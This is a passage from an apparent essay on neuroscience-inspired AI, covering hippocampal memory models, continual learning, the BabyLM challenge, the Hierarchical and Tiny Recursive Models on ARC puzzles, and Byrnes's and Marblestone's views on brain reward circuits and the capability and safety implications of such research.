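Fixed random connections turn each combination into a pattern of activity in the hippocampus. Connections in the other direction, which the circuit learns once and then keeps, pull a distorted pattern back to the correct combination. To store an experience, the circuit selects an address and strengthens the connections between it and the neurons that represent what the animal sensed. A partial reminder later activates a rough version of the address, the circuit corrects it, and the corrected address brings back the experience. Chandra and colleagues compare the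 fixed part to a clothesline on which any clothes can hang.

The circuit can perfectly recall as many patterns as it has hippocampal neurons. Beyond that point, it loses detail gradually, so storing twice as many patterns roughly halves the information it recovers from each one. It also remembered images better than an autoencoder (a network that learns to reproduce its inputs) of the same size, even though backpropagation trained every connection in the autoencoder and many of Vector-HaSH's connections were fixed. As with Monty, a good built-in structure worked better than learning everything.

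Chandra and colleagues also taught the circuit 11 rooms one after another, with no replay. It could work out its location in the earlier rooms from their landmarks as well as before, but its recall of the landmarks became less vivid. This doesn't undermine the case for replay, because the circuit was only remembering particular rooms, whereas the slow system in the 1995 theory learns what many experiences have in common.

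Vector-HaSH's most striking result is its memory for sequences, such as the events of a day. An ordinary Hopfield-style network has to rebuild each whole pattern from the one before, and it fails within about 50 steps. Vector-HaSH only has to remember which way to move from one address to the next, which takes two numbers. With 500 hippocampal neurons, it accurately recalled a path of 14,000 addresses. It also recalled sensory experiences attached to such a path in the right order, but with less detail as the path got longer.

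These are simulations, and the real hippocampus may work differently. Ila Fiete, the senior researcher, calls Vector-HaSH a "first-draft model" in MIT's *How one brain circuit encodes memories both places and events*.

Vector-HaSH's value to AI is also uncertain. An animal has to fit a lifetime of memories into a limited number of neurons, but a company can store a language model's entire history on a cheap disk. Gershman and colleagues, who include Fiete, argue that even in people the main limit on memory is retrieval rather than storage. If so, engineers would learn more from how the brain chooses useful addresses than from how many it has. Vector-HaSH gives each new experience a random address, which helps keep experiences separate but doesn't indicate which ones are relevant to each other. Gershman and colleagues leave open whether the brain combines fixed addresses with learned ones,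 and whether AI should.

### Learning a place in one visit

Vector-HaSH assumes that neurons can form a memory after one experience, and neuroscientists have discovered how they might do this. Hebbian learning links neurons that are active at nearly the same time, but related events often happen several seconds apart.

Bittner, Milstein and colleagues (2017), in *Behavioral time scale synaptic plasticity underlies CA1 place fields*, found a different rule in hippocampal place cells, which fire when an animal is in a particular location. When a place cell produced an unusual burst of activity, the cell strengthened inputs that arrived seconds before or after the burst, even though those inputs had not caused it. A single burst could be enough to make the cell fire in a new location. An animal running at 20 centimetres per second covers 60 centimetres in three seconds, so the cell could learn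 to fire on the approach to a place as well as at the place itself.

*Bidirectional synaptic plasticity rapidly modifies hippocampal representations* connects changes in what a hippocampal neuron represents to a calcium spike in its dendrites. In related theories, recent activity leaves a temporary mark on a connection between neurons, and a later signal turns the mark into a lasting change. An AI system could use such marks to link an action with a later result.

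Engineers can already write simple versions of one-shot learning. Gershman and colleagues describe a rule for storing memory keys that resembles the one in the hippocampus. With a step size $\eta$, it is:

$$\Delta K_i = \eta\, m\, g_i\,(x - K_i)$$

$K_i$ is the key in memory slot $i$, and $x$ is the input. The signal $m$ is 1 when the system should store something and 0 otherwise, and $g_i$ is 1 only for the slot that has gone unused the longest. If $\eta$ is 1, that slot copies the input in one step and the other slots stay the same.

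Programmers can already overwrite the oldest item in a list, so it would be more useful to learn from neuroscience how the brain sets $m$. A system that runs for years has to decide what is worth remembering. Gershman and colleagues suggest that $m$ could come from a chemical signal such as dopamine or acetylcholine. Fellous and colleagues note that such chemicals control whether and how much different parts of the brain learn, and do so more subtly than today's AI training methods.

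In *Credit Assignment via Behavioral Timescale Synaptic Plasticity*, Cone, Clopath and Costa bring the hippocampal rule closer to being a general learning rule by generalising it and applying it to artificial networks, including networks that learn from correct answers. To speed up AI, the rule would still have to outperform backpropagation in a fair comparison, which predictive coding has not yet done.

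### Continual learning in late 2026

AI companies are already working on the memory problem without waiting for neuroscientists to solve it. Language models can now process millions of tokens at once, and several newer systems explicitly use ideas from the brain. HippoRAG 2 links facts from different documents so that a model can retrieve them by association. Google's Titans has a memory module that keeps learning while the model reads, and Google's Nested Learning approach updates different parts of a model at different speeds. Flourish is also developing a product inspired by the hippocampus.

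Even so, most deployed systems have fixed weights. Fellous and colleagues give examples of the problems this causes. A program that reads medical images may perform worse at a new hospital that uses different scanners, and it can't correct itself. A self-driving car that meets an unusual junction learns from it only after its maker has collected data from the whole fleet and sent out an update.

It is unclear how much this matters for general AI. HM could improve at a skill without remembering his practice sessions. A language model with good notes has roughly the opposite condition, since it can look up what happened yesterday but its weights haven't changed to make it better at the job. People who think general AI needs continual learning argue that years of experience give a person judgement that notes can't capture. Against this, a model can also pick up new methods from examples in its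 prompt, and a prompt of millions of tokens can hold many examples. The best test would be to give the same model a project lasting months, once with notes alone and once with notes and regular updates to its weights.

Updating the weights is harder than adding a store of notes. Developers could copy the brain's solution by mixing new experiences with old training data, and unlike the brain, they can keep the original data. But they would have to do this for every copy of a model that learned something different, and check each time that nothing important had been lost. They would also need a way to choose which experiences to include, since many conversations contain mistakes or attempts to mislead the model.

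A mathematical result that Gershman and colleagues review offers some hope. The weights of a simple network layer after training equal its starting weights plus a sum of terms, one for every training example:

$$W = W_0 + \sum_n x_n^{\top} e_n$$

Each term combines an input $x_n$ with the error signal $e_n$ it produced. In this sense, the layer still contains a trace of everything it learned, and forgetting may mean that later traces mask earlier ones. If so, restoring access to an old skill could be easier than teaching it again, but the result applies to single layers and doesn't provide a method for restoring that access.

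The roadmap from the National Science Foundation workshop also suggests that adding memory to AI systems will be easier than achieving lifelong learning. Fellous and colleagues expect researchers to test memory modules that operate at several speeds inside existing AI systems within five years. They think agents that accumulate knowledge for years without getting worse are ten to twenty years away.

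### How much a memory discovery could speed up AI

A discovery about memory could spread quickly because developers know they need a memory module and can attach one to a model they already have. By contrast, predictive coding may need new chips, and the Thousand Brains Project is building a new kind of system from scratch. If the lack of continual learning is the main thing that stops language models from running long projects, a method that solved this could bring general AI much closer, and companies could adopt it within months.

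But most of the findings so far would add little to this risk. The theory of complementary learning systems has been public since 1995, and AI developers have used replay for even longer. Attention already gives transformers fast associative memory. Vector-HaSH and one-shot plasticity mainly concern how to store memories quickly and in large numbers, which computers do well. So many companies are working on AI memory that they might find a missing method soon after a neuroscientist did, which would limit the acceleration.

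A discovery about consolidation would be riskier. Neuroscientists don't fully know how the brain selects experiences for replay, or how the cortex absorbs them without losing what it had already stored. A consolidation procedure that worked in a large language model would supply the connection between fast and slow memory that current systems lack. A neuroscientist could test a procedure for this risk by checking whether it lets a small model learn a long series of related tasks with less computation than ordinary retraining on a mixture of old and new data.

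Research on memory could also make AI safer. Fellous and colleagues attribute hallucinations, in which a model confidently states something false, partly to the lack of any record of what the model has and hasn't experienced. Vector-HaSH can tell familiar inputs from new ones by checking whether its hippocampal neurons fire at their usual rate. A similar signal could indicate when a language model is dealing with something unfamiliar, though false claims can also be familiar.

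Keeping the two memory systems separate might also help with oversight. If an AI system stored new experiences as readable records and changed its weights only at set times, its developers could inspect the records before each change and repeat their safety tests afterwards. They couldn't do this if the system changed its weights after every conversation. The brain's design doesn't guarantee this benefit, because developers could let consolidation run automatically, and records stored as patterns of numbers rather than text would be hard to inspect.

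## Learning from few examples: the Hierarchical Reasoning Model

Memory research mostly concerns what a system learns after deployment. People also seem to need far less experience than language models to become competent in the first place.

### A child's words and a model's tokens

A child hears roughly 100 million words by early adolescence. In the BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition that started in 2023, entrants compete to train the best language model on at most that many words, or 10 million in a smaller track. Developers typically train large language models on trillions of words, according to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026).

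Few leading companies publish the exact amount, but Meta said in 2024 that it had trained its Llama 3.1 models on more than 15 trillion tokens. A token is often only part of a word. In *Different Corpora, Different Skills?* (2026), 10 million words of BabyLM text came to 19.5 million tokens, or 1.95 tokens per word. At that rate, the child's 100 million words are 195 million tokens, and the ratio is:

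$$\frac{15\times10^{12}}{1.95\times10^{8}} \approx 77{,}000$$

Large models usually split text less finely than this. If every token were a whole word, the ratio would be 150,000. A large model therefore trains on roughly 100,000 times as many words as a child hears.

This ratio exaggerates how much better children are at learning. They also see, touch and taste things, which a word count doesn't include. Fellous and colleagues point out that the brain's language network is anatomically separate from the systems for other kinds of thinking, so much of human thought may not depend on language. Evolution also prepared the child's brain in advance. The model also learns much more than the child, including dozens of languages, several programming languages and the contents of medical textbooks. No teenager could learn all that from 100 million words, however efficient their brain, because most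 of it wouldn't be in those words.

### Why people might need less data

The brain may have a better learning rule than backpropagation, with predictive coding as one candidate. It may start life with useful structure. Inborn rewards may steer a child towards things worth learning. Or children may learn faster because they choose their own experience, like a baby who drops a spoon again and again to see what happens. All of these could be true, but they would be useful to engineers in different ways. A learning rule might be a single procedure that a programmer could copy, whereas innate structure might consist of hundreds of separate tricks.

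In 2019 Anthony Zador, who also led the proposal for the embodied Turing test, argued that the genome is too small to specify the brain's wiring directly. The human brain has about $10^{11}$ neurons with at least 1,000 connections each, or at least $10^{14}$ connections in total. Identifying one neuron among $10^{11}$ takes about 37 bits, because $2^{37}$ is a little over $10^{11}$, so a full list of connections would take about $3.7\times10^{15}$ bits. The genome has about 3 billion letters, each one of four, so it can hold at most 6 billion bits (750 megabytes), which is about 600,000 times too small for the list.

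Zador concluded that the genome must contain compact rules for wiring the brain, such as which types of cell connect to which. He called the genome's limited space the genomic bottleneck. He thought it might even help animals, because only wiring patterns that are useful in many situations are worth the space.

The argument leaves open how much of the brain's content is innate. A short rule can produce a large and intricate pattern, so an animal with a small genome could still be born with many abilities. But the argument limits one common reply to the data comparison, that evolution has already done the brain's pre-training. The genome holds only 750 megabytes, including the instructions for building the rest of the body, while the weights of a large language model can take up hundreds of gigabytes. A baby can't inherit anything like a language model's store of facts. It is more likely to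 inherit a rough wiring plan, a way of learning and a set of rewards. If those are what make people efficient, their description is fairly short, and engineers who found it might be able to copy it quickly.

### What BabyLM has found

BabyLM gives some evidence about these explanations, because every entrant has the same limit on training words. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the most popular approach in the 2025 round was curriculum learning, which means arranging the training text in a helpful order, for instance from simple to complex. As in earlier years, this approach did less well than changing the network's design or its training objective, the task it is trained to do.

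The 2024 winner, GPT-BERT, was trained both to predict the next word and to fill in hidden words. The method served as a baseline in 2025, and no entry in the 100-million-word track beat it. Its best version scored 63.0 on the language tasks, compared with 58.4 for the best new entry. In the 10-million-word track, the winner scored 58.3, one point above the best baseline. The winner's training software kept changing which words to hide, favouring those the model predicted least well. This is a little like choosing one's own experience, although the text itself stayed the same.

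Feedback from a teacher helped less. In one track, a small model wrote endings for stories, a larger model scored them for coherence, readability and creativity, and the small model learned from the scores. It narrowly won the track, but Charpentier and colleagues concluded that such methods were not yet as effective as ordinary training on natural text. *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning inspired by child development isn't enough either. The rewards used in this work are poor substitutes for a child's, so the results don't rule out rewards as an explanation.

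Pictures didn't help either. Only one team entered the 2025 track for text and images, and its model did worse than both baselines. Entrants had to use image data that another network had already processed, which may have held them back. Captioned photographs are also very different from what a child sees. For 2026, BabyLM dropped the separate tracks for images and interaction and allowed both in the main tracks.

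Speech to children is also not especially good training text. *Qwenfant* (2026) cites a finding that some of it lowers benchmark scores, and reports better results from text that a large language model had summarised and translated. This improvement comes partly from the large model's own training, which used far more language than any child encounters. In The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge*, a 2024 participant took a more favourable view of child-inspired methods, writing that taking some inspiration from how people acquire language can improve learning.

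These small models are surprisingly good at grammar. A common test presents pairs of similar sentences and checks whether the model gives the grammatical one a higher probability. According to Charpentier and colleagues, some models trained on 100 million words did about as well on this test as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Entrants in the 2026 round can also train models in Dutch and Chinese (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, 2026). *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that by early May the best scores on such tests were between 78.6% and 81.7%, depending on the language, compared with 50% for guessing.

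Other abilities need more data. The small models still score well below people on tests of language understanding, and they are much worse than children at noticing when a speaker breaks the unwritten rules of conversation. They also can't reliably learn a new task from examples in a prompt. Charpentier and colleagues cite research in which models developed the mechanism for this only after training on 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. That is roughly 13 to 26 times the BabyLM budget, which is a large gap but much smaller than a factor of 100,000.

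BabyLM therefore shows that the overall ratio is a poor guide to any particular skill. It also shows that engineers can improve sample efficiency without a new learning rule, since changing only what a network practises produced the best results. But this doesn't explain how children learn. Wilcox et al. (2025) concluded from the first challenge that models can learn robust generalisations about language from a human-sized dataset, though not yet through mechanisms plausible in people. The 2026 rules in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) also let entrants train on their text ten times, while a child hears most sentences once.

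### Slow and fast modules

While BabyLM was inspired by what children experience, researchers at Sapient Intelligence, a company in Singapore, took inspiration from the brain itself. Their paper *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li et al., June 2025) describes a network that learned difficult puzzles from about 1,000 examples. The network, HRM, had only 27 million parameters and no pre-training on text.

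Wang and colleagues based HRM on how the cortex seems to divide its work. Higher areas combine information over longer periods, while lower areas handle immediate details. The brain also has slow rhythms of 4 to 8 cycles per second and fast ones of 30 to 100, and its many feedback connections let it refine an answer over time. HRM has a slow module for planning and a fast module for detailed calculation, though Wang and colleagues add that the modules don't correspond directly to particular brain rhythms.

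Both modules are small transformers. Each keeps a state, which is a large set of numbers that it updates as it works:

$$z_L \leftarrow f_L(x, z_L, z_H) \ \text{ twice}, \qquad \text{then} \qquad z_H \leftarrow f_H(z_L, z_H)$$

Here $x$ is the puzzle, $z_L$ is the fast module's state and $z_H$ is the slow module's state. The slow state stays fixed while the fast module updates twice. The slow module then updates once using the result, which gives the fast module a new starting point. After another such round, the network produces its answer from the slow state.

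The network then repeats this process up to 16 times, each time starting from the states it has just reached. During training, the software compares the answer with the correct one after each pass and adjusts the weights, a method called deep supervision. The network also learns to estimate when its answer is good enough to stop.

Ordinary backpropagation would store every step of such a calculation and send the error back through all of them. HRM's training method sends the error back only through the last update of each module. This saves memory, and Wang and colleagues consider it more biologically plausible.

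### What 1,000 examples meant

HRM attracted most attention for its result on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles with coloured grids. Each puzzle shows two or three pairs of grids in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has two attempts to apply the rule to a new grid. HRM solved 40.3% of the public test puzzles. OpenAI's o3-mini-high, a language model trained on far more data, solved 34.5%, and an ordinary transformer of HRM's size with the same training solved 21%.

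HRM also reportedly reached nearly perfect accuracy on very hard Sudokus when trained on 3.8 million puzzles. With 1,000 training puzzles, it solved 55% of the test set, which was still remarkable because the ordinary transformer solved none.

The figure of 1,000 examples also excludes the variants made from them. The researchers made up to 1,000 variants of each ARC puzzle by rotating it, flipping it, moving it or swapping its colours, and they shuffled the Sudokus in ways that kept them valid. These variants add no new puzzles, but they contain human knowledge about which changes leave a puzzle's rule intact, much as Monty's designers built in the geometry of rotation. The network also practised far more than a person would. In a later experiment on the same Sudokus, training covered the set about 50,000 times.

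Wang and colleagues looked for signs that HRM had come to resemble a brain. They used a measure called the participation ratio, which estimates how many independent ways a network's activity varies:

$$\text{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

Each $\lambda_i$ is the amount of variation in one direction. If activity varies equally in two directions, the ratio is $2^2/2 = 2$. If one direction has nine times as much variation as the other, the ratio is $10^2/82$, or about 1.2. After training on Sudoku, the slow module's ratio was about 90 and the fast module's about 30. Before training, the two were nearly equal. Higher areas of the mouse cortex also have a higher ratio than lower ones, by a factor of about 2.25, compared with 2.98 in HRM.

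Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this similarity is only a correlation. It may also have a simpler explanation. The network reads out its answer from the slow state, and the answers to 100 different Sudokus differ in many ways.

### ARC Prize takes HRM apart

ARC Prize, the foundation behind the puzzles, tested HRM on tasks that were not available online. Its analysis, *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, reports verified scores of 32% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder version. The foundation considered the first score impressive for such a small model and the second too low to count as meaningful progress.

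Its researchers then ran ablations, in which they removed or replaced one part at a time to see how much it contributed. They first replaced the slow and fast modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size and kept everything else. The transformer came within about five percentage points of HRM, although nobody had tuned it for the task. HRM also did more computation, which could account for some of the difference.

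The outer loop, in which the network repeatedly refines its own answer, mattered much more. One round of refinement raised the score by 13 points, and using eight passes instead of one doubled the score. Most of the benefit came from training with the loop. A network trained with up to 16 passes scored over 15 points higher than one trained without refinement, even when both had only one pass at each test puzzle.

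ARC Prize also examined where HRM's knowledge came from. HRM had trained on the example pairs from 960 puzzles, including the 400 it was later tested on, but not on the answers to the test grids. When ARC Prize left out the other 560 puzzles, the score fell only from 41% to 31%. HRM had therefore learned most of what it needed by adjusting its weights to fit the test puzzles' own examples. CompressARC, a system that trains on one puzzle at a time and has no brain-inspired hierarchy, scores between about 20% and 34% on ARC-AGI-1, according to ARC Prize.

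To solve a puzzle's test grid, HRM receives only the grid and an identification code, not the puzzle's examples. It must have learned during training which rule goes with that code, so it can't attempt a puzzle whose code it hasn't trained on. Because people can solve unfamiliar puzzles, HRM is a poor model of how they learn from few examples.

Engineers didn't need a discovery about the cortex to build a refinement loop. ARC Prize notes that an earlier AI design, the Universal Transformer, already had one, along with a way of deciding when to stop. Wang and colleagues could still argue that their outer loop is brain-inspired too, since they link deep supervision to brain rhythms that control when learning occurs, and repeated refinement to feedback in the cortex.

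### A smaller model without the biology

Four months after HRM, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, presented the Tiny Recursive Model, or TRM. She found HRM's biological arguments unhelpful, because they made it hard to tell which parts of the design did what. In her interpretation, the slow state is simply the current answer, $y$, and the fast state is the working, $z$. A single two-layer network updates both:

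$$z \leftarrow f(x, y, z) \ \text{ six times}, \qquad \text{then} \qquad y \leftarrow f(y, z)$$

The model needs its intermediate reasoning as a record of how it reached its answer, and it needs to store the answer separately so that the reasoning doesn't have to contain it. This doesn't depend on planning at one speed and calculating at another.

With 7 million parameters, TRM scored 44.6% on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-2, compared with 40.3% and 5.0% for HRM. A version with 5 million parameters scored 87.4% on the hard Sudokus, compared with 55% for HRM. Jolicoeur-Martineau then changed one feature at a time.

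| Version of TRM | Sudokus solved |
|---|---|
| Full design | 87.4% |
| Separate networks for answer and working | 82.4% |
| Four layers and fewer repetitions | 79.5% |
| Working split into several states | 77.6% |
| One state for both answer and working | 71.9% |
| Error sent back only through the last updates | 56.5% |

HRM used separate networks, four layers and the shortened error calculation, and adding any of these to TRM made it perform worse. The shortened calculation lowered performance by far the most. Wang and colleagues had defended that calculation partly as biologically plausible, so in this case the largest improvement came from making the training less like learning in a brain.

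TRM still has some of HRM's weaknesses. It depends on identification codes, and *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) found that it solved nothing when the code was blank or random. Almost 11 points of its score came from solving 1,000 variants of each puzzle and taking a majority vote.

The idea of slow and fast processing may still have something to it. TRM did worse with a single state, and Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, found a way to fix this by making different parts of one state change at different speeds:

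$$s \leftarrow (1-a)\,s + a\,f(s, x)$$

This is slightly simplified. The rate $a$ is 1 for the fastest numbers in the state, which the network replaces completely at every step. For the slowest numbers, $a$ is 1/49, so they keep about 98% of their previous value at each step. The network reads its answer only from the slower half. This version beat TRM's published scores by 5.4 points on ARC-AGI-1 and 0.5 on ARC-AGI-2.

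Glass and colleagues attribute the improvement to regularisation, making it harder for a network to memorise its training examples. A single-state network without the slow numbers solved over 99% of its training Sudokus but little more than half of the new ones. So different speeds seem to help, but probably by limiting memorisation rather than by separating slow planning from fast calculation. Combining several speeds in one network is also an old idea in AI.

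### Brain-inspired labels and ARC scores in late 2026

HRM worked, and its creators sincerely based it on the brain, but neither fact shows that a discovery about the brain made it work. Showing that requires removing the brain-inspired part, keeping the data and computation the same, and measuring how much performance drops. ARC Prize ran nearly this test and found a small drop. The same test would be useful for any NeuroAI result, including results that seem to confirm fears about brain research. For example, a neuroscientist who took HRM's publicity at face value might have concluded that studies of brain rhythms were dangerous to publish.

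The biology may have had an indirect effect, since it led Wang and colleagues to try the design, and Jolicoeur-Martineau built on their work. But looped networks already existed, so someone would probably have tried them on these puzzles before long.

Large language models have overtaken these small networks. By July 2026, ARC Prize had verified ARC-AGI-1 scores of 98% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 97.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Gemini's run cost $0.52 per puzzle, while HRM's had cost $1.48, including training. On ARC-AGI-3, a newer benchmark on which people can solve every task, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September 2026 under ARC Prize's standard conditions.

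The large models' scores show that AI companies could master the benchmark without HRM's kind of efficiency. Because those models benefited from trillions of words of training, their scores aren't evidence that they learn more efficiently than HRM. It is also unclear whether HRM's design would help with anything but puzzles. *CosmicFish-HRM* (2026) notes that the original HRM couldn't produce open-ended text, and describes an attempt to build HRM's central idea into a small language model.

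### Where fewer examples would matter

A real advance in sample efficiency would matter least in mathematics and programming, where automatic checking already lets developers generate as much practice as they can afford. It would also do little for factual knowledge, because even a perfect learner can't know a fact it has never seen and can't infer.

Learning from few examples would matter more where experience is scarce. Many languages have little text, and *BabyBabelLM* (2025) cites research on isiXhosa, a South African language, that ran into this problem. Robots collect experience slowly, and a hospital may see only a few patients with a rare disease. For general AI, the most important case is probably long projects. A company's founder may need years to find out whether an early decision was right, and no developer can run a million such projects to collect training data. A system that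 could learn good judgement from ten of them would be much closer to general AI.

An advance of this kind could spread quickly. Jolicoeur-Martineau trained TRM for the ARC puzzles in about three days on four chips, so a university group could check a similar claim within a week. It would be harder to tell whether the advantage lasted as the amount of data grew. Suppose a new method needed only a tenth of the usual text to reach a given score. If that ratio held at 100 million, a billion and ten billion words, the method would probably make leading models much stronger, and its capability risk would be high. If the advantage disappeared by a billion words, the method would mainly help speakers of languages with little available text, such as isiXhosa.

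Efficient learning could also affect safety directly. A system that learned from a few examples might need fewer corrections to understand what its users wanted. But developers can currently make a model less dangerous by leaving documents about weapons out of its training data, and this would work less well if the model could learn from a handful of pages they missed.

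## Reward circuits and brain wiring maps

Children may learn from few examples because inborn rewards steer them towards things worth learning. Byrnes and Adam Marblestone, a former neuroscience researcher at Google DeepMind, both want neuroscientists to study the circuits that produce these rewards, to help people align AI. Byrnes wants this done before neuroscientists discover how the cortex learns, which he believes would lead quickly to superhuman AI. Marblestone suspects that the reward circuits also explain much of the brain's efficiency. If he is right, discoveries about them could also make AI more powerful, and Byrnes's preferred order would be less safe than it seems.

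### What it means to learn from scratch

In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (2026), Byrnes estimates that more than 90% of the human brain by volume, including the cortex, striatum and cerebellum, learns from scratch. At first, the output of these regions helps the animal no more often than chance would. He compares them to a new flash drive, which contains nothing useful until someone saves a file on it.

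Genes supply these parts with a learning rule, the large-scale wiring between areas, and settings such as how fast each area learns, so the parts are not a blank slate. An animal can also learn from scratch without learning about the outside world. Byrnes imagines a bird that is born able to judge whether a song is good but unable to sing one. It would learn to sing by trial and error, so its singing would be both instinctive and learned.

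The hypothalamus and brainstem work from birth. Mice, for example, have a brainstem circuit that detects a dark shape expanding overhead, often a bird of prey. This circuit connects directly to another for running away. In *Two subsystems*, Byrnes compares this part of the brain to company software full of specific rules, such as getting goosebumps when cold. Some of these circuits change with experience, but only in narrow ways. One in the mouse hypothalamus in effect counts the fights a mouse has won and makes a frequent winner more aggressive.

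### Does the cortex really start with nothing?

If Byrnes is right, the brainstem and hypothalamus must control everything useful that a newborn does. He cites Blumberg and Adolph, who argued in 2023 that the cortex doesn't control a baby's eyes, face, head or limbs at birth and takes over slowly during the first year and beyond. But experiments on babies are hard to interpret. Researchers have argued for decades about whether newborns imitate an adult who sticks out his tongue, since newborns also stick out their tongues in response to flashing lights and bursts of music. By three months, a baby has also been awake for about 4 million seconds, which is plenty of time to learn.

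Cortical uniformity, the idea behind the Thousand Brains Project, also fits the theory. If the cortex's circuits contained specialised knowledge at birth, it would be harder to explain why they look so alike.

In a discussion of *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, a defender of its thesis points to experiments that rerouted a ferret's visual input to the cortex that normally handles sound, and to blind people whose visual cortex learned to interpret echoes. A critic replies that different people, and even different species, use much the same regions for particular tasks. That could be because the same nerves bring the same inputs to those regions. The ferret experiments show that the cortex is flexible, but a region could start out with some useful wiring for hearing and still adapt to sight.

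Byrnes's least familiar argument concerns granule cells, tiny neurons that combine their inputs in a huge number of ways. The human cerebellum has about 50 billion of them, more than half of all the neurons in the brain. At the smallest scale their connections seem random, and genetically identical fruit flies have different connections in a similar structure. Other neurons can't use a random mixture until they have learned which combinations matter. The argument is good wherever such cells occur, but some areas of the cortex don't have them.

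Byrnes says his confidence comes mostly from how many facts about the brain and behaviour he has explained with the theory. This is weaker evidence than an experiment, because he also judges whether his explanations succeed.

Evolutionary psychologists who believe in innate modules, such as Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, take the opposite view, as do AI researchers who compare evolution to pre-training. Byrnes complains that many discussions of innate ability, including Zador's 2019 argument about the genome, treat the brain as a single unit. An animal that can do something at birth must have useful wiring somewhere, but that wiring could be in the brainstem. Refuting Byrnes would require finding cortical circuits that do important jobs before the animal has had any chance to learn them.

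### How a drive finds a learned idea

The brainstem can react to something small and dark moving quickly across the skin, but the word "spider" can also make a person shudder. The genome can't specify which neurons in the cortex will represent that word, because they take on the role only through learning. Evolution must therefore have produced a way to connect fixed drives to ideas learned after birth.

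Byrnes proposes that the brain does this with many small predictors, which he calls Thought Assessors. As Marblestone explains in Asterisk, each one receives signals from the cortex and learns to predict one response of the hypothalamus or brainstem, such as crying or running away. There may be hundreds or thousands of them. A simple version could work like this:

$$p = \sum_i w_i x_i, \qquad \Delta w_i = \eta\,(s-p)\,x_i$$

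Here $x_i$ is the activity of a neuron in the cortex, $w_i$ is the strength of its connection to the predictor, and $p$ is the prediction. The signal $s$ is 1 if the person flinches and 0 if not, and $\eta$ sets the size of each change. Suppose $\eta$ is 0.5 and a child sometimes meets a spider in the garden. One neuron in her cortex represents spiders and another represents the garden.

| Experience | Flinch | Prediction | New spider weight | New garden weight |
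|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider in the garden | Yes | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Garden alone | No | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Spider in the garden | Yes | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| Garden alone | No | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.19 |

The predictor is learning to ignore the garden. If somebody now tells the child there is a spider on her back, the spider neuron fires and the predictor forecasts a flinch, although her brainstem has detected nothing. The hypothalamus and brainstem can then use this prediction to compute a reward, so the child also learns to avoid situations that merely remind her of spiders.

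As a social example, Marblestone says in Patel's interview *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain* that he would be ashamed if Yann LeCun heard him explain LeCun's ideas badly. No gene refers to AI researchers or podcasts, but predictors trained on simpler signs of friendship and status could learn to respond to both.

Some evidence supports parts of this theory. Byrnes notes in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* that researchers have found cells in the rodent hypothalamus that control aggression, and others that control parenting and social behaviour. This supports his view that friendship and a sense of justice ultimately come from the same part of the brain as hunger, but it doesn't show that predictors connect these drives to abstract ideas. The fruit fly offers better evidence for separate predictors, because it has about 20 kinds of dopamine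 neuron, which send signals to different compartments of its learning centre. Marblestone admits that testing the theory in mammals without a better map of the brain would be "something of a fishing expedition".

### Would the learning algorithm be enough?

Byrnes expects the cortex's learning algorithm to be fairly simple. People invented quantum mechanics, which is nothing like the problems our ancestors faced, so evolution can't have given us a special mechanism for it. He thinks only a general method could have made this possible, one that relies on broad regularities such as things being made of other things. Researchers also wouldn't have to decipher everything an adult brain has learned, just as an engineer can write a short training program without understanding the network it produces.

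They could also leave out much of the brain, since some people live independently and hold down jobs without a cerebellum. The few drives that Byrnes considers necessary for intelligence, such as curiosity, may be easy to build. He thinks scaling up and debugging a finished design would probably add only a couple of years. For these reasons, he wishes everyone would stop trying to work out the details of the brain's learning algorithms until safety research has made much more progress.

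He is far less certain when researchers will discover the algorithms, and says it could take five years or a hundred. He guesses that superintelligent brain-like AI will arrive in 5 to 25 years, though possibly earlier or later.

The weak point in his argument is that a simple, general algorithm isn't necessarily better than backpropagation, which engineers already have and which is also simple and general. Marblestone takes seriously the possibility that the cortex uses a crude version of backpropagation to learn through a few layers. If so, discovering the cortex's algorithm would do little for AI, even though it would be a major advance in neuroscience.

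Byrnes could point out that people developed language, science and a world economy without anyone to copy. He thinks billions of today's language models could not do the same in thousands of years. This is a good reason to believe that brains have something language models lack, but it might be the training signals or the ability to keep learning throughout life, rather than the learning algorithm. Byrnes's prediction of a rapid leap to superhuman AI is most plausible if the algorithm is the difference.

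### Are rewards a capability finding?

Marblestone describes a learning system by its architecture, its learning rule, its starting weights and its training signals. He thinks AI researchers have neglected the training signals. Much of a language model's training relies on one simple signal, how well the model predicted the next token. In 2016 he proposed that evolution had given the brain many signals, which train different parts of the cortex at different stages of development and together act as a curriculum.

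A model of infant vision that Ullman, Harari and Dorfman published in 2012 illustrates how this could reduce the experience needed for learning. The infant in the model starts with two crude built-in detectors instead of thousands of labelled pictures. The first detects events in which one moving thing makes another move. A hand usually causes such movements, so the detector labels examples of hands without a teacher. The second detects faces, which helps the infant find people's eyes. By assuming that people tend to look at their hands, the infant can learn to judge where someone is looking. It can then attend to whatever its parents are attending to, which makes it much easier to learn from them.

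The hypothesis also fits the small size of the genome. A reward might take no more information than a line of computer code, so a thousand of them would take up little of the genome. A 2023 study by Fei Chen and colleagues found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. Marblestone sees this as a sign that evolution built most of its specialised wiring there, because a neuron that must find a particular partner without learning probably needs its own molecular label. But these regions also regulate breathing, temperature and hormones, so many of the cell types may play no part in teaching the cortex.

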